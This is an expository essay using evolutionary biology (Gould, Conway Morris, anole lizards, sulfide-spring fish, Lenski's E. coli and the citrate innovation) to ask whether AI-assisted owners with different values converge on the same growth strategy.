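# Whether competitors with different values end up with the same growth-maximizing strategy: convergence and contingency in evolution and economics

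## The question and the terms it needs

When owners of capital compete over a long time, competition may make them alike, or their differences may last. Evolutionary biologists disagree about a similar question, whether lineages that face similar conditions evolve similar forms. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made that dispute famous in 1989 by asking whether life would turn out the same if its history ran again. Economists have argued since Armen Alchian's 1950 work that competition removes firms and investors who do worse than their rivals. The question now also arises for owners who let AI systems manage their resources. If everyone's AI is equally good, unequal skill no longer explains why some owners' resources grow faster than others', and differences in what the owners want explain more of the gap.

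### Three principals

A *principal* is a person, family, firm or state that owns resources and has others, including AI systems, act on its behalf. Suppose three principals start on the same day with equal capital. The museum founder wants to endow museums, the poverty reliever wants fewer people to be poor, and the accumulator wants to own as much as possible. Each has an equally capable AI system that faithfully does what its principal wants.

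A principal's *values* are what it ultimately wants its resources used for and how it is willing to obtain them. If the poverty reliever refuses to earn money from high-interest loans to poor households, that refusal is part of its values. A *strategy* is a principal's rule for saving, investing, spending, taking risks and dealing with rivals. Because a strategy is a rule, two principals with the same strategy can make different purchases when they face different prices.

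The *growth rate* measures how fast a principal's resources multiply. If wealth goes from W₀ to W₁ over T years, the average rate is ln(W₁/W₀)/T. A principal's *share of wealth* is its wealth divided by the total wealth of all principals, and it can fall while the principal grows richer. The *growth-maximizing strategy* is the one with the highest long-run growth rate, given what competitors do.

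For a gambler who bets repeatedly at fixed, favourable odds, the growth-maximizing strategy is the Kelly rule of 1956, under which the gambler stakes the amounts that maximize the expected logarithm of wealth. The rule uses the logarithm because each bet multiplies wealth by some factor, and the average logarithm of those factors determines how fast wealth grows in the long run.

Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, point out that asset prices set the odds in a market, and that these prices change with how other traders save and invest. The definition therefore needs the words "given what competitors do". Blume and Easley also repeat Alchian's caution, which later writers often dropped, that a firm only has to do better than its actual rivals, just as a slow runner can win a race against slower ones. So a strategy can take over a market without being growth-maximizing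 if nobody in the market has tried a better one.

### Performance, strategy and values

*Convergence* means that different starting points lead to similar outcomes. The word is of little use until one says which outcomes.

Suppose that after fifty years all three principals have grown at 5% a year. The museum founder did it with forests and farmland, the poverty reliever by running a bank, and the accumulator by buying up patents. Their performance has converged, but they still use different strategies. Biologists often see this pattern. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) reviews experiments in which initially identical populations evolve side by side under identical conditions. The populations tend to stay close in overall fitness, their success at surviving and reproducing, but differ more in their traits and underlying genes. Populations that are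 about equally fit in the environment where they evolved often perform less alike in others. Similarly, the forests, the bank and the patents could easily grow at different rates after a war or a change in the law, even after five decades of equal growth.

Suppose instead that all three reinvest all their income, hold the same assets in the same proportions, and spend nothing for the first fifty years. Their strategies have converged during that time, so an auditor could not tell them apart, but their values have not changed. In year fifty-one, one starts building museums, another starts giving money to poor families, and the accumulator keeps reinvesting.

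Values would converge only if the competitors' aims changed, for instance if the museum founder, after decades of watching the balance rise, came to care about the balance and lost interest in museums. The accounts for those fifty years would look the same whether the founder still wanted to build museums or had lost interest. Competitors with the same values can also follow different strategies, since two accumulators who disagree about which technology will be profitable will invest differently.

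### Choice, copying and selection

Principals can come to act alike by *choice*, when each works out separately that the same strategy best serves its own aim. They can also come to act alike by *copying*, as when the museum founder sees the accumulator growing faster and imitates it. Under *selection*, nobody changes what they do, but those who act differently shrink to a negligible share of the total.

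Suppose the museum founder and the accumulator grow at 5% a year, while the poverty reliever gives away part of its income every year and grows at 3%. The poverty reliever's share of their combined wealth starts at a third, falls to about 7% after a hundred years, and is about 0.16% after three hundred. By then it owns some 7,000 times its starting capital, still has the same goal and follows the same rule, and has relieved poverty for three centuries. It may have done very well by its own standards, but the population of principals, weighted by wealth, now consists almost wholly of fast growers.

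The biologists Levins and Lewontin (1983), in *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution*, called change of this kind variational. The group changes because the proportions of its different types shift, although no member changes. They contrasted this with transformational change, in which the group changes because each member does. Stars, for example, evolve as a class because every star passes through the same life history. Choice and copying are transformational in the broad sense that the principals themselves change, but Levins and Lewontin had in mind changes driven from within, and imitating a rival hardly fits that description. They knew of no variational historical process besides the evolution of living things, although Alchian had described one in firms three decades earlier.

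The philosopher Elliott Sober drew the sharper conclusion that natural selection cannot explain why an individual organism has its traits, as opposed to that same individual having different ones. *What selection can and cannot explain* (Helgeson 2013) defends this claim against a later critic. The claim is easier to accept for principals than for organisms, because the poverty reliever is there from beginning to end and we can check that it did not change. Selection explains why fast growers hold nearly all the wealth in year three hundred, but not why the accumulator wanted to grow.

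Selection also acts on principals' behavior, and on their goals only as far as those goals affect it. If the museum founder and the accumulator follow identical strategies, competition will not systematically move wealth from one to the other, however long it lasts.

Blume and Easley list learning and selection as separate reasons why market outcomes might come to match the predictions of models with fully rational traders. An economist who saw only the outcomes could not tell whether the poor judges had improved or gone broke. The difference is large for the three principals, because the poverty reliever still controls a third of the wealth if the poor judges improved, but almost none if they went broke.

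### Selection, mutation and drift

In biology, *natural selection* occurs when some variants in a population out-reproduce others because they are better adapted to the environment, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Population Genetics* (2006). If the difference is at least partly genetic, the genes behind it become more common. *Mutation*, a change in the hereditary material, supplies the variety that selection needs. Mutations have causes, but biologists call them random because, as Levins and Lewontin explain, those causes operate without regard to what the organism needs.

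*Genetic drift* is change in a population through chance in who happens to reproduce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* illustrates it with a blindfolded person who draws coloured balls from an urn. If half the balls are red and half white, a draw of a thousand will almost always come within five percentage points of an even split. A draw of ten will come that close only if it splits five and five, which happens about one time in four. Drift is strongest in small populations for the same reason. If the urn is repeatedly refilled in the proportions just drawn and ten more balls are taken, the mix changes at random until one colour disappears and cannot return. Drift can also eliminate a beneficial mutation in a large population, because only a few individuals carry the mutation when it is new, as Blount and colleagues note.

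On one prominent philosophical account, described in the encyclopedia, heritable physical differences between variants cause their difference in success under selection but not under drift. The same distinction applies to capital. If lightning burns down the poverty reliever's warehouse but could as easily have struck the accumulator's, the loss resembles drift. But if the poverty reliever loses everything because its strategy was to keep all its stock in one building, the loss is selection against that strategy, even though lightning caused the fire.

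The parallel between evolution and economics is limited because mutations arise without regard to need, whereas a principal can deliberately look for a better strategy and adopt it within a year. Unlike bacteria in a flask, principals in an economy can therefore change their strategies through choice and copying much faster than selection would.

### Two senses of contingency

An outcome is *contingent* if it depends on earlier events that could have gone differently. The philosopher John Beatty (2006), in *Replaying Life's Tape*, found two claims in Gould's use of the word. The first is unpredictability, meaning that identical populations in identical environments can end up different. In Beatty's example, a computer simulation of a population of one hundred with drift but no selection, two runs from the same starting point reach different gene frequencies. The second claim is causal dependence,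 meaning that where a lineage ends depends on where it began.

Causal dependence is worth stating because some processes lack it. A marble at the bottom of a bowl could have rolled there from anywhere inside the rim, and you can't tell from its position where it started. Gould held that evolution does have causal dependence. Whales and fish both lack legs, but whales descend from four-legged animals and still have the remnants of a pelvis.

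A test of unpredictability would run the three principals' history twice from the same capital, AI systems and world. A drought in year ten might ruin the museum founder's farmland in one run but not the other. A test of causal dependence would change the start, giving the museum founder a software company instead of the farmland, and look for any trace of the difference two centuries later. If the founder ends up with the same assets either way, the starting point did not affect the outcome, as with the bowl. Beatty combines the two senses by calling an outcome contingent when earlier states were necessary, or nearly necessary, for it but not sufficient.

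Gould wavered between rewinding to an identical start and altering some early event. In a later essay, *Replaying Life's Tape – No Miracles Required*, Beatty argues for the identical start, because an altered one leaves the source of the alteration unexplained.

Eric Cyr Desjardins (2009), in *Historicity in biology*, began from the idea that historical processes retain information from their past. Ereshefsky and Turner (2019), in *Historicity and explanation*, report that he later expressed this idea as three conditions. There must be several possible past states, there must be several possible outcomes, and the probability of an outcome must depend on what happened earlier. In their example, an outcome lies beyond two forks, each with an even chance of going the right way, so its probability is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Lowering the chance at the first fork to 0.2 reduces that probability to 0.1.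 Desjardins also distinguishes sensitivity to the starting state from *path dependence*, in which the route taken in between matters as well, so two principals with the same start can diverge in year forty.

Ereshefsky and Turner dispute some of this, especially Beatty's view that history matters only in a world that is not deterministic. Their objection seems right for present purposes, because the museum founder cannot foresee the drought even if it was determined long ago. Ereshefsky and Turner also agree with Desjardins, against Beatty, that a contingent outcome can be highly probable. If competitors converged on one strategy in nine runs out of ten, that convergence would be predictable but could still have depended on events that went differently in the tenth.

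### What permanent divergence would take

A difference may last a long time and still eventually disappear. The economic historian David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, supplies the concept needed to distinguish such differences from permanent ones. A process is *ergodic* if the long-run probability of finding it in any given state is the same wherever it began, and path dependent otherwise. The simplest path-dependent case has two or more absorbing regions, which are sets of states that the process can enter but never leave. If there is only one absorbing region, the process can take different routes but will end up there; David calls such a system "pre-destined".

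For the principals to diverge permanently in strategy, at least two ways of managing wealth must each be stable once adopted, and both must be within reach from where the principals start. Slow change alone does not make a divergence permanent. Permanence is hard to establish by observation, because a process whose starting point stops mattering after ten thousand years looks the same, over a century, as one whose starting point always matters. Biologists have a partial remedy. Beatty describes how they thaw frozen ancestors of a population that turned out differently and let them evolve again many times, to learn whether that lineage had already acquired a capacity the others lacked. Economies can't be rerun this way, so claims about permanence there have to rest on an argument about mechanism, either what would stop a principal from switching or what would happen to one that didn't switch.

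The poverty reliever in the earlier example never changes its mind, so it diverges permanently from the accumulator, but its share of wealth goes to zero. Any constant gap in growth rates, however small, has this effect because the ratio of the faster-growing fortune to the slower one increases without limit. A gap of a tenth of a percentage point doubles the ratio about every 700 years. So principals with different values can each keep a substantial share of the world's wealth permanently only if they converge in performance, meaning that their long-run growth rates are equal.

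## Gould, Conway Morris and the record of convergent evolution

The modern dispute over whether evolution would repeat itself began with fossils from the Burgess Shale in British Columbia. They are the remains of soft-bodied sea animals that lived about 530 million years ago, soon after most major groups of animals first appeared. Charles Walcott, who discovered the site in 1909, treated the animals as early members or ancestors of living groups. Harry Whittington, Derek Briggs and Simon Conway Morris later re-examined the fossils and concluded that many fitted no known group. Gould built a general view of evolution on their work, and Conway Morris became the best-known opponent of that view.

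### Gould's argument

In *Wonderful Life*, Gould first argues that animal life began with more basic designs than it has now. He distinguishes diversity, the number of species, from disparity, the range of body plans. Half a million species of beetle add a lot to diversity but little to disparity, because nearly all of them share one plan. Whittington and his colleagues reconstructed about 25 basic plans among the Burgess arthropods, the jointed-legged animals that today include insects and crabs. Only four of those plans led to groups that lasted. Gould also considers whether unusually good preservation could explain the variety, but sites from later periods that preserve soft bodies equally well, such as the Jurassic limestone of Solnhofen in Germany, contain almost nothing outside the familiar groups.

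Some of this evidence has weakened. Researchers had reconstructed *Hallucigenia*, the strangest of the Burgess animals, upside down. As a reviewer of Gould's book pointed out in The New York Review of Books, the corrected reconstruction showed that it was a relative of the living worm-like animal *Peripatus*. Each such correction removes one design from the list of vanished designs, although the reviewer still accepted that the early animals were immensely varied.

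Gould then argues that the survivors did not win on merit. They were not more common or visibly better built than the animals that died out. Collectors have found only about half a dozen specimens of *Sanctacaris*, which belonged to one of the four successful groups, whereas the abundant *Marrella* left no descendants. He adds that mass extinctions change the rules of survival without warning. If a pond dries up, fish superbly adapted to it die, while a clumsy lungfish survives thanks to a feature that evolved for some other purpose. Gould admits that he does not know for sure that survival was a lottery. His case rests mostly on nobody having found an advantage in the survivors, but some advantages, such as resistance to a disease, could easily leave no trace in a fossil.

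Gould concludes from these two claims that each replay would produce a different living world. If ten of a hundred designs survive, there are more than 17 trillion possible sets of survivors. If survival were purely random, two replays would share one survivor on average (10 × 10/100 = 1).

But different survivors need not produce a very different world. The descendants of ten other designs might also have evolved into fast swimmers, burrowers, grazers and predators. To reach his conclusion, Gould therefore also has to assume that lineages with different ancestors will not evolve similar bodies and ways of life, an assumption Conway Morris rejects.

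### Conway Morris's reply

Conway Morris once agreed with Gould. He wrote in a 1985 paper, which Gould quotes, that if evolution were rerun, the successful body plans might have included wiwaxiids, an extinct group of small, scale-covered sea animals, instead of molluscs. He later changed his mind and answered Gould at length in *The Crucible of Creation* (1998).

Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, argues that evolution has "surprisingly few choices" because few solutions work, so natural selection repeatedly brings unrelated lineages to the same ones, whatever their histories. He supports this with cases of convergence at every scale, from molecules to social behaviour. Insects, for example, detect smells with proteins that have the same general architecture as the light-detecting proteins in their eyes but a separate origin. A single-celled parasite in the gut of a marine worm has evolved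 to resemble a tapeworm, with a structure for attaching itself and segments that break off.

Conway Morris also addresses the objection that repeated evolution can depend on a single ancestor that arose by chance. Flight evolved at least twice, and perhaps four times, among the theropods, the dinosaurs from which birds descend, but theropods already walked on two legs and had feathers or something like them. He replies that theropod-like bodies also evolved more than once. *Effigia*, a Triassic reptile that was not a dinosaur, looked much like the later ostrich-like dinosaurs, and palaeontologists had mistaken its close relative *Shuvosaurus* for one of them. He would extend the argument to reptiles, four-legged animals and still earlier groups, and he concludes that something very like a human was inevitable.

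This answer works only as far back as the examples go. *Effigia* and the theropods were both reptiles with a backbone and four limbs, so we can't infer from their resemblance how likely backbones were to evolve. Conway Morris accepts that mitochondria, the structures that release energy in complex cells, seem to have originated only once, but he suggests that later convergence may have hidden additional origins. That is possible, but if every apparently unique event might conceal a repetition, uniqueness can no longer count as evidence against his view.

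### Why a list of convergences cannot settle the dispute

Blount and colleagues point out that sabre teeth evolved at least three times among the Carnivora, the order that includes cats and dogs, and once each in two other groups of mammals. That makes at least five times in all, but nobody knows how many lineages faced the same conditions and did not evolve sabre teeth. If six lineages faced those conditions, sabre teeth were close to inevitable, but if a hundred did, only 5% evolved them. For most of the famous cases of convergence, we don't know how many lineages faced the same conditions.

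Examples of evolution that did not converge are also easy to list. Blount and colleagues name the platypus, chameleons, elephants, octopuses and humans as forms that evolved only once. They also mention New Zealand, which had no native land mammals apart from bats. The islands produced flightless parrots, giant snails and a ground-foraging bat, rather than the close substitutes for the missing mammals that Conway Morris's view might lead one to expect.

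Counting independent cases of convergence is harder still because lineages that look independent often share genes and ways of building a body. Two related species may evolve the same trait because both inherited the same limited set of options. Such cases fit Gould's view as well as Conway Morris's, since evolution could be predictable within a group even if the group's shared inheritance was an accident.

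The count also depends on how finely one describes the trait. Wings evolved independently in birds, bats and insects, which gives three origins, but the wings differ in construction and aerodynamics. *Convergence and parallelism in the evolution of plant metabolism* (Scossa, Bulut and colleagues, 2026) reports that C4 photosynthesis, which concentrates carbon dioxide inside the leaf, evolved independently at least 61 times, with different enzymes, chemical pathways and leaf anatomies. Any particular combination of enzymes and anatomy therefore evolved fewer times than the function did.

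Conway Morris can undercount contingency, but Gould's supporters can just as easily overcount it. When two lineages evolve differently in what seems to be the same environment, the cause may be chance, but it may also be a difference between their environments that nobody measured.

### Are unique innovations really unique?

The palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij compared 23 innovations that seem to have evolved only once, including the genetic code, sex, feathers and human language, with 55 that evolved repeatedly, according to UC Davis' *Life, the Remake*. He found that the unique innovations were mostly very old, whereas the repeated ones tended to be more recent. If accidents produced unique innovations at a steady rate, they should instead turn up throughout the history of life.

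He attributed the age pattern to the loss of evidence over time. If several lineages evolved a trait two billion years ago and all but one died out without leaving fossils, the trait would now look unique. *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation* reports his conclusion that convergence has probably been frequent throughout the history of life. The pattern fits that conclusion, but it would also appear if early evolution really had been less repeatable.

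Vermeij's later study of fossil molluscs, with Tracy Thomson, suggests a real change. According to UC Davis, early molluscs evolved a unique trait about once every 2 million years, but the rate began to fall roughly 444 million years ago, dropping to about one every 9 million years. Mollusc shells fossilize well, so missing evidence is a less convincing explanation here than it is for the genetic code.

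A trait can also be rare because the first organisms to evolve it prevented others from establishing it. Phototrophy, the use of light as a source of energy, evolved only twice, by two very different chemical routes. *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy* (2026) proposes that the organisms that used these routes filled the available niches, so later beginners could not compete. If so, phototrophy may be easy to evolve, and a replay of evolution would probably produce it again, though perhaps by another route. Rarity alone therefore doesn't show that an innovation was improbable or that history could easily have gone without it.

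### Lizards, woodpeckers and sticklebacks

Comparisons are more informative when biologists know in advance which lineages faced similar conditions, and islands come close to allowing this. About 140 species of *Anolis*, a genus of small, mostly insect-eating lizards, live in the Caribbean. Biologists sort many of them into six types by habitat and build. For example, those that live near the ground on tree trunks have long legs, and those that live on twigs have short legs and tails. *Patterns, Mechanisms and Genetics of Speciation in Reptiles and Amphibians* notes that most of the six types occur on each of the four largest islands, Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico.

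In 1998, Jonathan Losos and his colleagues worked out how the species were related to test whether each type had evolved once and then spread from island to island. As Zachary Blount recounts in American Scientist (2017), a twig lizard on one island is almost never closely related to the twig lizards on another. Its closest relatives are more often lizards of other types on its own island. So the same set of types evolved separately on each island. Here we can also see where a type failed to evolve, because it is missing from that island's set.

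How strongly the lizards converged depends on the measure. *A new, fast method to search for morphological convergence with shape data* compared the body proportions of species within each type and found significant convergence in five of the six types, all except the trunk lizards. It also lists results from two older measures, one of which finds convergence in four types and the other in three, including the trunk lizards. Only the crown-giants, large lizards of the treetops, show convergence by all three measures.

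Poe and Anderson (2019), in *The existence and evolution of morphotypes in Anolis lizards*, guarded against a different bias, that of starting from the Caribbean types and looking for examples of them. They used a clustering method to group 336 species by nine traits, then compared 76 mainland communities with 91 island ones. They concluded that islands and mainland differ in which forms live together, but that adaptive radiation, the rapid branching of one ancestor into many specialized species, does not distinguish the islands from the mainland.

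These lizards are all closely related. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, are much more distant relatives, but both dig grubs out of wood and eat them. Woodpeckers use a hammering beak and a long, bristly tongue, while the aye-aye uses chisel-like teeth and a long, thin finger. Blount and colleagues attribute the difference to ancestry, since birds had no teeth or fingers to modify and primates had no beak. In the terms used for the three principals, the two converged in performance but not in strategy, so counting them as a convergence because both eat grubs would hide how different their methods are.

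Threespine sticklebacks, small fish that have settled in many lakes and streams, show that even populations of one species can evolve in only partly similar ways. In a 2017 study, Stuart and colleagues compared pairs of neighbouring lake and stream populations. Some pairs had diverged in much the same way, while others had diverged in very different ways. How closely the pairs matched was correlated with differences in habitat structure, food and parasites. Much of what looked like historical accident may therefore have been adaptation to local differences among lakes and among streams.

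### When convergence occurs: two studies from 2026

Tobler, Greenway and Kelley (2026), in *Ecology drives the degree of convergence*, tested that explanation across a much wider range of relatives. Ten lineages of livebearing fish, separated by up to 40 million years of evolution, have independently colonized springs full of hydrogen sulfide, a gas that poisons respiration. The researchers measured the activity of 11,390 genes in 118 gill samples from these lineages and ten related ones in ordinary water. For each of the 45 possible pairs of spring lineages, they counted the genes whose activity had shifted in both.

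The counts ranged from 0 to 412. Some of the genes that break down sulfide shifted in most pairs, and the most consistent genes shifted in 38 of the 45. The researchers then tested whether ecology or ancestry explained the differences between pairs. Pairs from springs that differed more in water chemistry and climate shared fewer shifts (standardized coefficient −0.34, 95% interval −0.51 to −0.17). The coefficient for evolutionary distance was 0.13 (95% interval −0.22 to 0.44), so there was no evidence that closer relatives converged more.

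That interval is wide enough to allow a moderate effect of ancestry. Tobler and colleagues also note that sulfide attacks cellular machinery that all animals share. This may leave few ways to adapt and so make ancestry matter less than it would elsewhere. The result also depends on the level of description. Three of the species live in the same spring and show very similar changes in gene activity, yet an earlier study found little sign of convergence in their genomes.

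Jiang, Pennell and Sallan (2026), in *Phenotypic complexity determines the predictability of molecular convergence*, simulated evolution to find out when lineages that evolve the same trait also use their genes in the same way. Each simulated lineage had 50 regulatory genes, which control the development of a new body part. The activity levels of these genes form a list X, a table C gives the effect of each gene on each feature of the body part, and selection favours a target z for those features. A lineage is perfectly adapted when CX = z.

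The number of features matters because each independent requirement selection imposes removes one degree of freedom. Suppose two genes have activity levels x₁ and x₂, and selection requires only that x₁ + x₂ = 10. One lineage can settle at 5 and 5 and another at 9 and 1. If selection also requires that x₁ − x₂ = 2, the only solution is 6 and 4. In general, when there are as many independent requirements as genes, at most one solution remains.

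The researchers ran 20 lineages at each level of complexity. Lineages that began with different gene activity ended up more alike when selection acted on more features. When lineages began from the same state, the differences between them first grew with complexity and then shrank. A simple target required little change, so these lineages stayed close to their common ancestor, while a very complex target left them few solutions. Convergence was weaker when the effects of the genes could also evolve, because the lineages then had more ways to reach the target.

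The simulation gives every lineage the same target and the same 50 genes, so it can't measure how often a complex trait would evolve in the first place. Scossa and colleagues suspect that chemically complex compounds evolve repeatedly less often, and cite paclitaxel, an intricate plant compound that few species make. The two ideas are compatible, because a complex trait may seldom evolve twice, but lineages that do evolve it may have to do so in much the same way.

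### Close relatives repeat each other more often

Across the comparative studies, Blount and colleagues find that, despite exceptions, populations of one species and closely related species evolve in similar ways more often than distant relatives do, and more often use the same genes when they converge. Conte and colleagues likewise found that lineages reused the same genetic changes less often the longer ago they had separated. *Mechanistic constraint and evolutionary history matter for the origin of innovation* (2026) argues that the trend arises because selection can only modify what a lineage already has, so the further apart lineages start, the more their routes tend to differ.

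The tendency of close relatives to converge through the same genes has exceptions in both directions. The same change in one protein altered the colouring of beach mice and mammoths, while populations of a single species sometimes reach the same trait through different genes. Environment may also explain part of the trend, since close relatives tend to live in similar places and in similar ways. The sulfide springs allow a partial check because the more closely related fish there did not live in more similar springs. Ecology predicted convergence among these fish, but ancestry did not. This evidence covers only one family of fish and one poison, which is too little to overturn the general trend, but it is a reason to doubt that shared ancestry explains all of it.

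The trend suggests, though only by analogy, that principals who start from similar institutions are more likely to arrive at the same strategy. Two family firms with the same company law, banks and accounting rules have much the same options to build on. A family firm and a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) have different options, and might grow equally fast by different methods, much as the woodpecker and the aye-aye get similar food by different methods. The sulfide fish suggest that principals from dissimilar institutions might still converge if they face the same prices, taxes and rivals, especially if only a few strategies work. The simulation suggests that if principals need only a high growth rate to compete, many portfolios may provide it, and that further requirements, such as surviving a bank run or a war, would narrow the choice.

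Because principals can choose and copy strategies, differences in their starting institutions should fade faster than differences in ancestry do among species, unless law or the principals' own values stop them from switching. The biological evidence covers only bodies, genes and behaviour, which correspond to strategy and performance, so it gives no reason to expect the principals' values to converge.

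## Replaying evolution with identical populations in the laboratory

Biologists have replayed evolution on a small scale, mostly with microbes, which reproduce within hours and survive freezing. Gould had written of replaying life's tape that "we can't possibly perform the experiment". In the laboratory, biologists also know how many populations faced the same conditions, a number missing from most lists of convergence in nature.

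### Three designs

Blount and colleagues distinguish three kinds of replay experiment. The most common is the *parallel replay*, in which several populations start from one clone (the genetically identical descendants of a single cell) and evolve separately under identical conditions. Any lasting difference between the populations must therefore come from chance, which affects which mutations occur and which of them survive. A parallel replay tests whether evolution is contingent in the sense of being unpredictable.

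An *analytic replay* tests whether an unusual evolutionary outcome causally depended on earlier events in the population's history. Researchers rerun evolution from frozen ancestors sampled at successive points in that history. If the outcome evolves again equally often from every sample, it didn't depend on anything that happened between the samples. If it evolves again only from the later ones, some event in between made it more likely, and researchers can look for the mutation responsible.

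A *historical difference experiment* tests causal dependence in another way. Researchers let populations evolve apart, or collect strains with different histories from the wild, and then move them all to the same new environment to see whether they become alike.

Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 laboratory studies covering 17 species. Parallel replays were used in 35 studies, analytic replays in 5 and historical differences in 14, and a few studies used more than one design. Replicate populations usually changed in the same general direction, but there were stark exceptions. In one study of algae living under raised carbon dioxide, five populations split between two very different responses. Blount and colleagues chose the studies for their variety, so the survey doesn't measure how often such splits occur.

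### Lenski's twelve populations

The longest parallel replay began in 1988, when the biologist Richard Lenski founded 12 populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single clone. Every day, researchers move 1% of each culture into a flask of fresh medium, where a small amount of glucose limits growth. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold before the glucose runs out, which takes about 6.6 generations (log₂ 100). Researchers freeze a sample of each population every 500 generations. The populations are never mixed, so each relies only on its own new mutations.

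Jeffrey Barrick, who took over the experiment in 2022, restarted the populations at generation 82,000 in September 2025, after the experiment returned from Texas to Michigan State University. His laboratory froze samples of generation 82,500 that November (Barrick 2025, *Return of the coli*). At 6.6 generations a day, an uninterrupted run would reach about generation 85,000 by December 2026.

To measure fitness, researchers mix evolved bacteria with a reference strain whose colonies have a different colour, let the two compete for the same glucose, and divide the evolved bacteria's growth rate by the reference strain's. A fitness of 1.7 relative to the ancestor means the evolved bacteria double 1.7 times for every doubling of the ancestor in the same flask. *The stagnation paradox* warns against reading this as faster growth in isolation. Grown alone, the evolved bacteria produced fewer cells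 than the ancestor did, partly because their cells are larger. Relative fitness is therefore closer to a principal's gain in share of wealth than to the growth of its wealth.

The populations have converged closely in fitness. *What is adaptation by natural selection?* reports that a typical population gained about 70% in fitness over 50,000 generations, while a typical pair of populations differed by only a few per cent. All 12 evolved larger cells. They also began growing almost at once after each transfer, instead of staying dormant for about an hour (Mauger, 2025, *'Evolution under a microscope' going strong at MSU*). Beneficial mutations occurred in many of the same genes in some or all of the populations, but rarely at the same position within the gene. Half the populations evolved much higher mutation rates.

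It is tempting to suppose that the 12 populations are alike because all of them have reached the best available design. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, tested whether fitness was approaching a limit. They compared two formulas, both fitted to earlier data, for average fitness *w* after *t* generations:

- with a ceiling: *w* = 1 + 0.7007*t*/(*t* + 4431)
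- without a ceiling: *w* = (0.00515*t* + 1)^0.0950

In the formula with a ceiling, the fraction approaches 1 as *t* grows, so fitness cannot exceed about 1.70. In the other, fitness keeps rising, but more and more slowly. The formulas give nearly the same results for the early generations, so the researchers ran more than 1,100 competitions using samples from generations 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000. They tested nine populations and left out three whose later bacteria no longer suited the standard test. Fitness rose 5.1% between generations 40,000 and 60,000, compared with predictions of 1.3% from the formula with a ceiling and 3.9% from the other.

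The populations were therefore still improving after more than 25 years in an environment about as simple and constant as a laboratory can provide. The formula without a ceiling, extended to generation 82,000, gives a fitness of about 1.78. Barrick wrote in August 2024, when the populations reached generation 80,000, that researchers did not yet know which population was the best competitor for glucose. If bacteria living on one sugar have not found their growth-maximizing strategy in that time, principals in a changing economy may not find theirs either. The principals could still perform about equally well, as these populations do, without any of them reaching the best possible strategy.

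Lenski and colleagues also found that the differences among populations were small but lasting. After allowing for measurement error, the standard deviation of fitness across the nine populations was about 4.5% to 5% at all three time points. Part of this variation came from three populations with mutation rates roughly 100 times the original, which were the three fittest every time. Another population, Ara+1, was always at least 4% below the rest. It gained less than any other population between generations 40,000 and 60,000, even though a less fit population has more room to improve and would be expected to catch up. The researchers think that its earlier mutations may have left fewer useful ones available. The remaining five populations, which had neither peculiarity, still differed by 1% to 2%.

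These differences last partly because the populations never compete with each other. If two populations that differ by 3% in fitness shared a flask in equal numbers, the slower one would fall behind by about a fifth of a doubling each day (0.03 × 6.6), and after a month the faster one would outnumber it by about 60 to 1. Lenski's experiment thus shows how closely evolution repeats itself in separate populations, but not that unequal competitors can persist side by side. Principals who trade in the same markets do compete, so they are more like bacteria in one flask.

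### The population that learned to use citrate

One of the 12 populations evolved very differently from the others. The medium contains citrate, which Lenski's team included to help the bacteria take up iron. Many bacteria can live on citrate, but *E. coli* normally can't when oxygen is present, because it does not bring citrate into the cell. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) gives the concentrations as 1,700 micromoles per litre of citrate and 139 of glucose. Every flask therefore held about 12 times as much citrate, which the bacteria weren't using, as glucose, which they were competing for.

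After about 31,000 generations, some bacteria in the population called Ara−3 began to use citrate. Zimmer (2008) reports in *A New Step In Evolution* that they made up 0.5% of the population at generation 31,500 and 19% within another thousand generations. By generation 33,000, some of their descendants could use citrate much better, and the population grew to several times its former size, making the flask visibly cloudier. None of the other 11 populations had evolved the ability by generation 80,000.

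Blount and colleagues consider two explanations for why such a useful ability was so rare. It might have required one extremely improbable mutation, which could have occurred in any population at any time. Or it might have required several mutations, the earlier of which gave no benefit on citrate and had to accumulate for other reasons. We can't distinguish between these explanations from the count of one population in 12. Nor can we estimate precisely how rare the outcome is, since one success in 12 trials is statistically compatible with a true probability anywhere from 0.2% to 38%.

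An analytic replay could test whether a single rare mutation was enough for the bacteria to use citrate. If it was, bacteria from any generation should be equally likely to acquire it. Blount and his colleagues restarted the population from clones taken at 16 points in its history and replayed its evolution thousands of times. Citrate use evolved again only in populations founded from clones of generation 20,000 or later. Some preparatory change had therefore happened by then, more than 10,000 generations before citrate use appeared in the original population.

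Later work reconstructed much of the sequence:

1. In the original ancestor, the ability to use citrate would have been slightly beneficial. But mutations that improved growth on glucose gave far larger advantages at that stage, so any rare citrate user would have lost out to bacteria carrying those.
2. Adaptation to glucose then altered the bacteria's metabolism so that using citrate became harmful.
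3. Between generations 10,000 and 29,000, further mutations made it slightly beneficial again. Some of them seem to have been adaptations to acetate, a waste product that the bacteria release when they feed on glucose.
4. Around generation 31,000, a rearrangement of the DNA switched on a gene for a citrate transporter that had been silent when oxygen was present. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* notes that this first made the bacteria only weak users of citrate.
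5. By then, mutations with large benefits on glucose had become scarce, so the weak citrate users survived long enough to acquire the mutations that made them strong ones.

In *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation*, Quandt, Gollihar and colleagues (2015) traced the preparation for citrate use partly to a change in the enzyme citrate synthase, and the later refinement of citrate use to another change in the same enzyme. Kliebenstein (2015), in *Evolution retraces its steps to advance*, points out that the two mutations had opposite effects. A biologist who compared only the ancestor with the final citrate users could easily have missed that the enzyme had changed.

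An outcome is also less contingent when the environment rewards it more strongly. Taylor's *Similar Data, Different Conclusions* recounts that other researchers later got *E. coli* to use citrate much sooner. Blount and colleagues reply that this took prolonged and intense selection for that one ability. Both results can be right, because bacteria in Lenski's flasks could always do well by improving slightly on glucose, so citrate use depended on an unlikely history. History matters less when researchers make citrate use the main way to survive.

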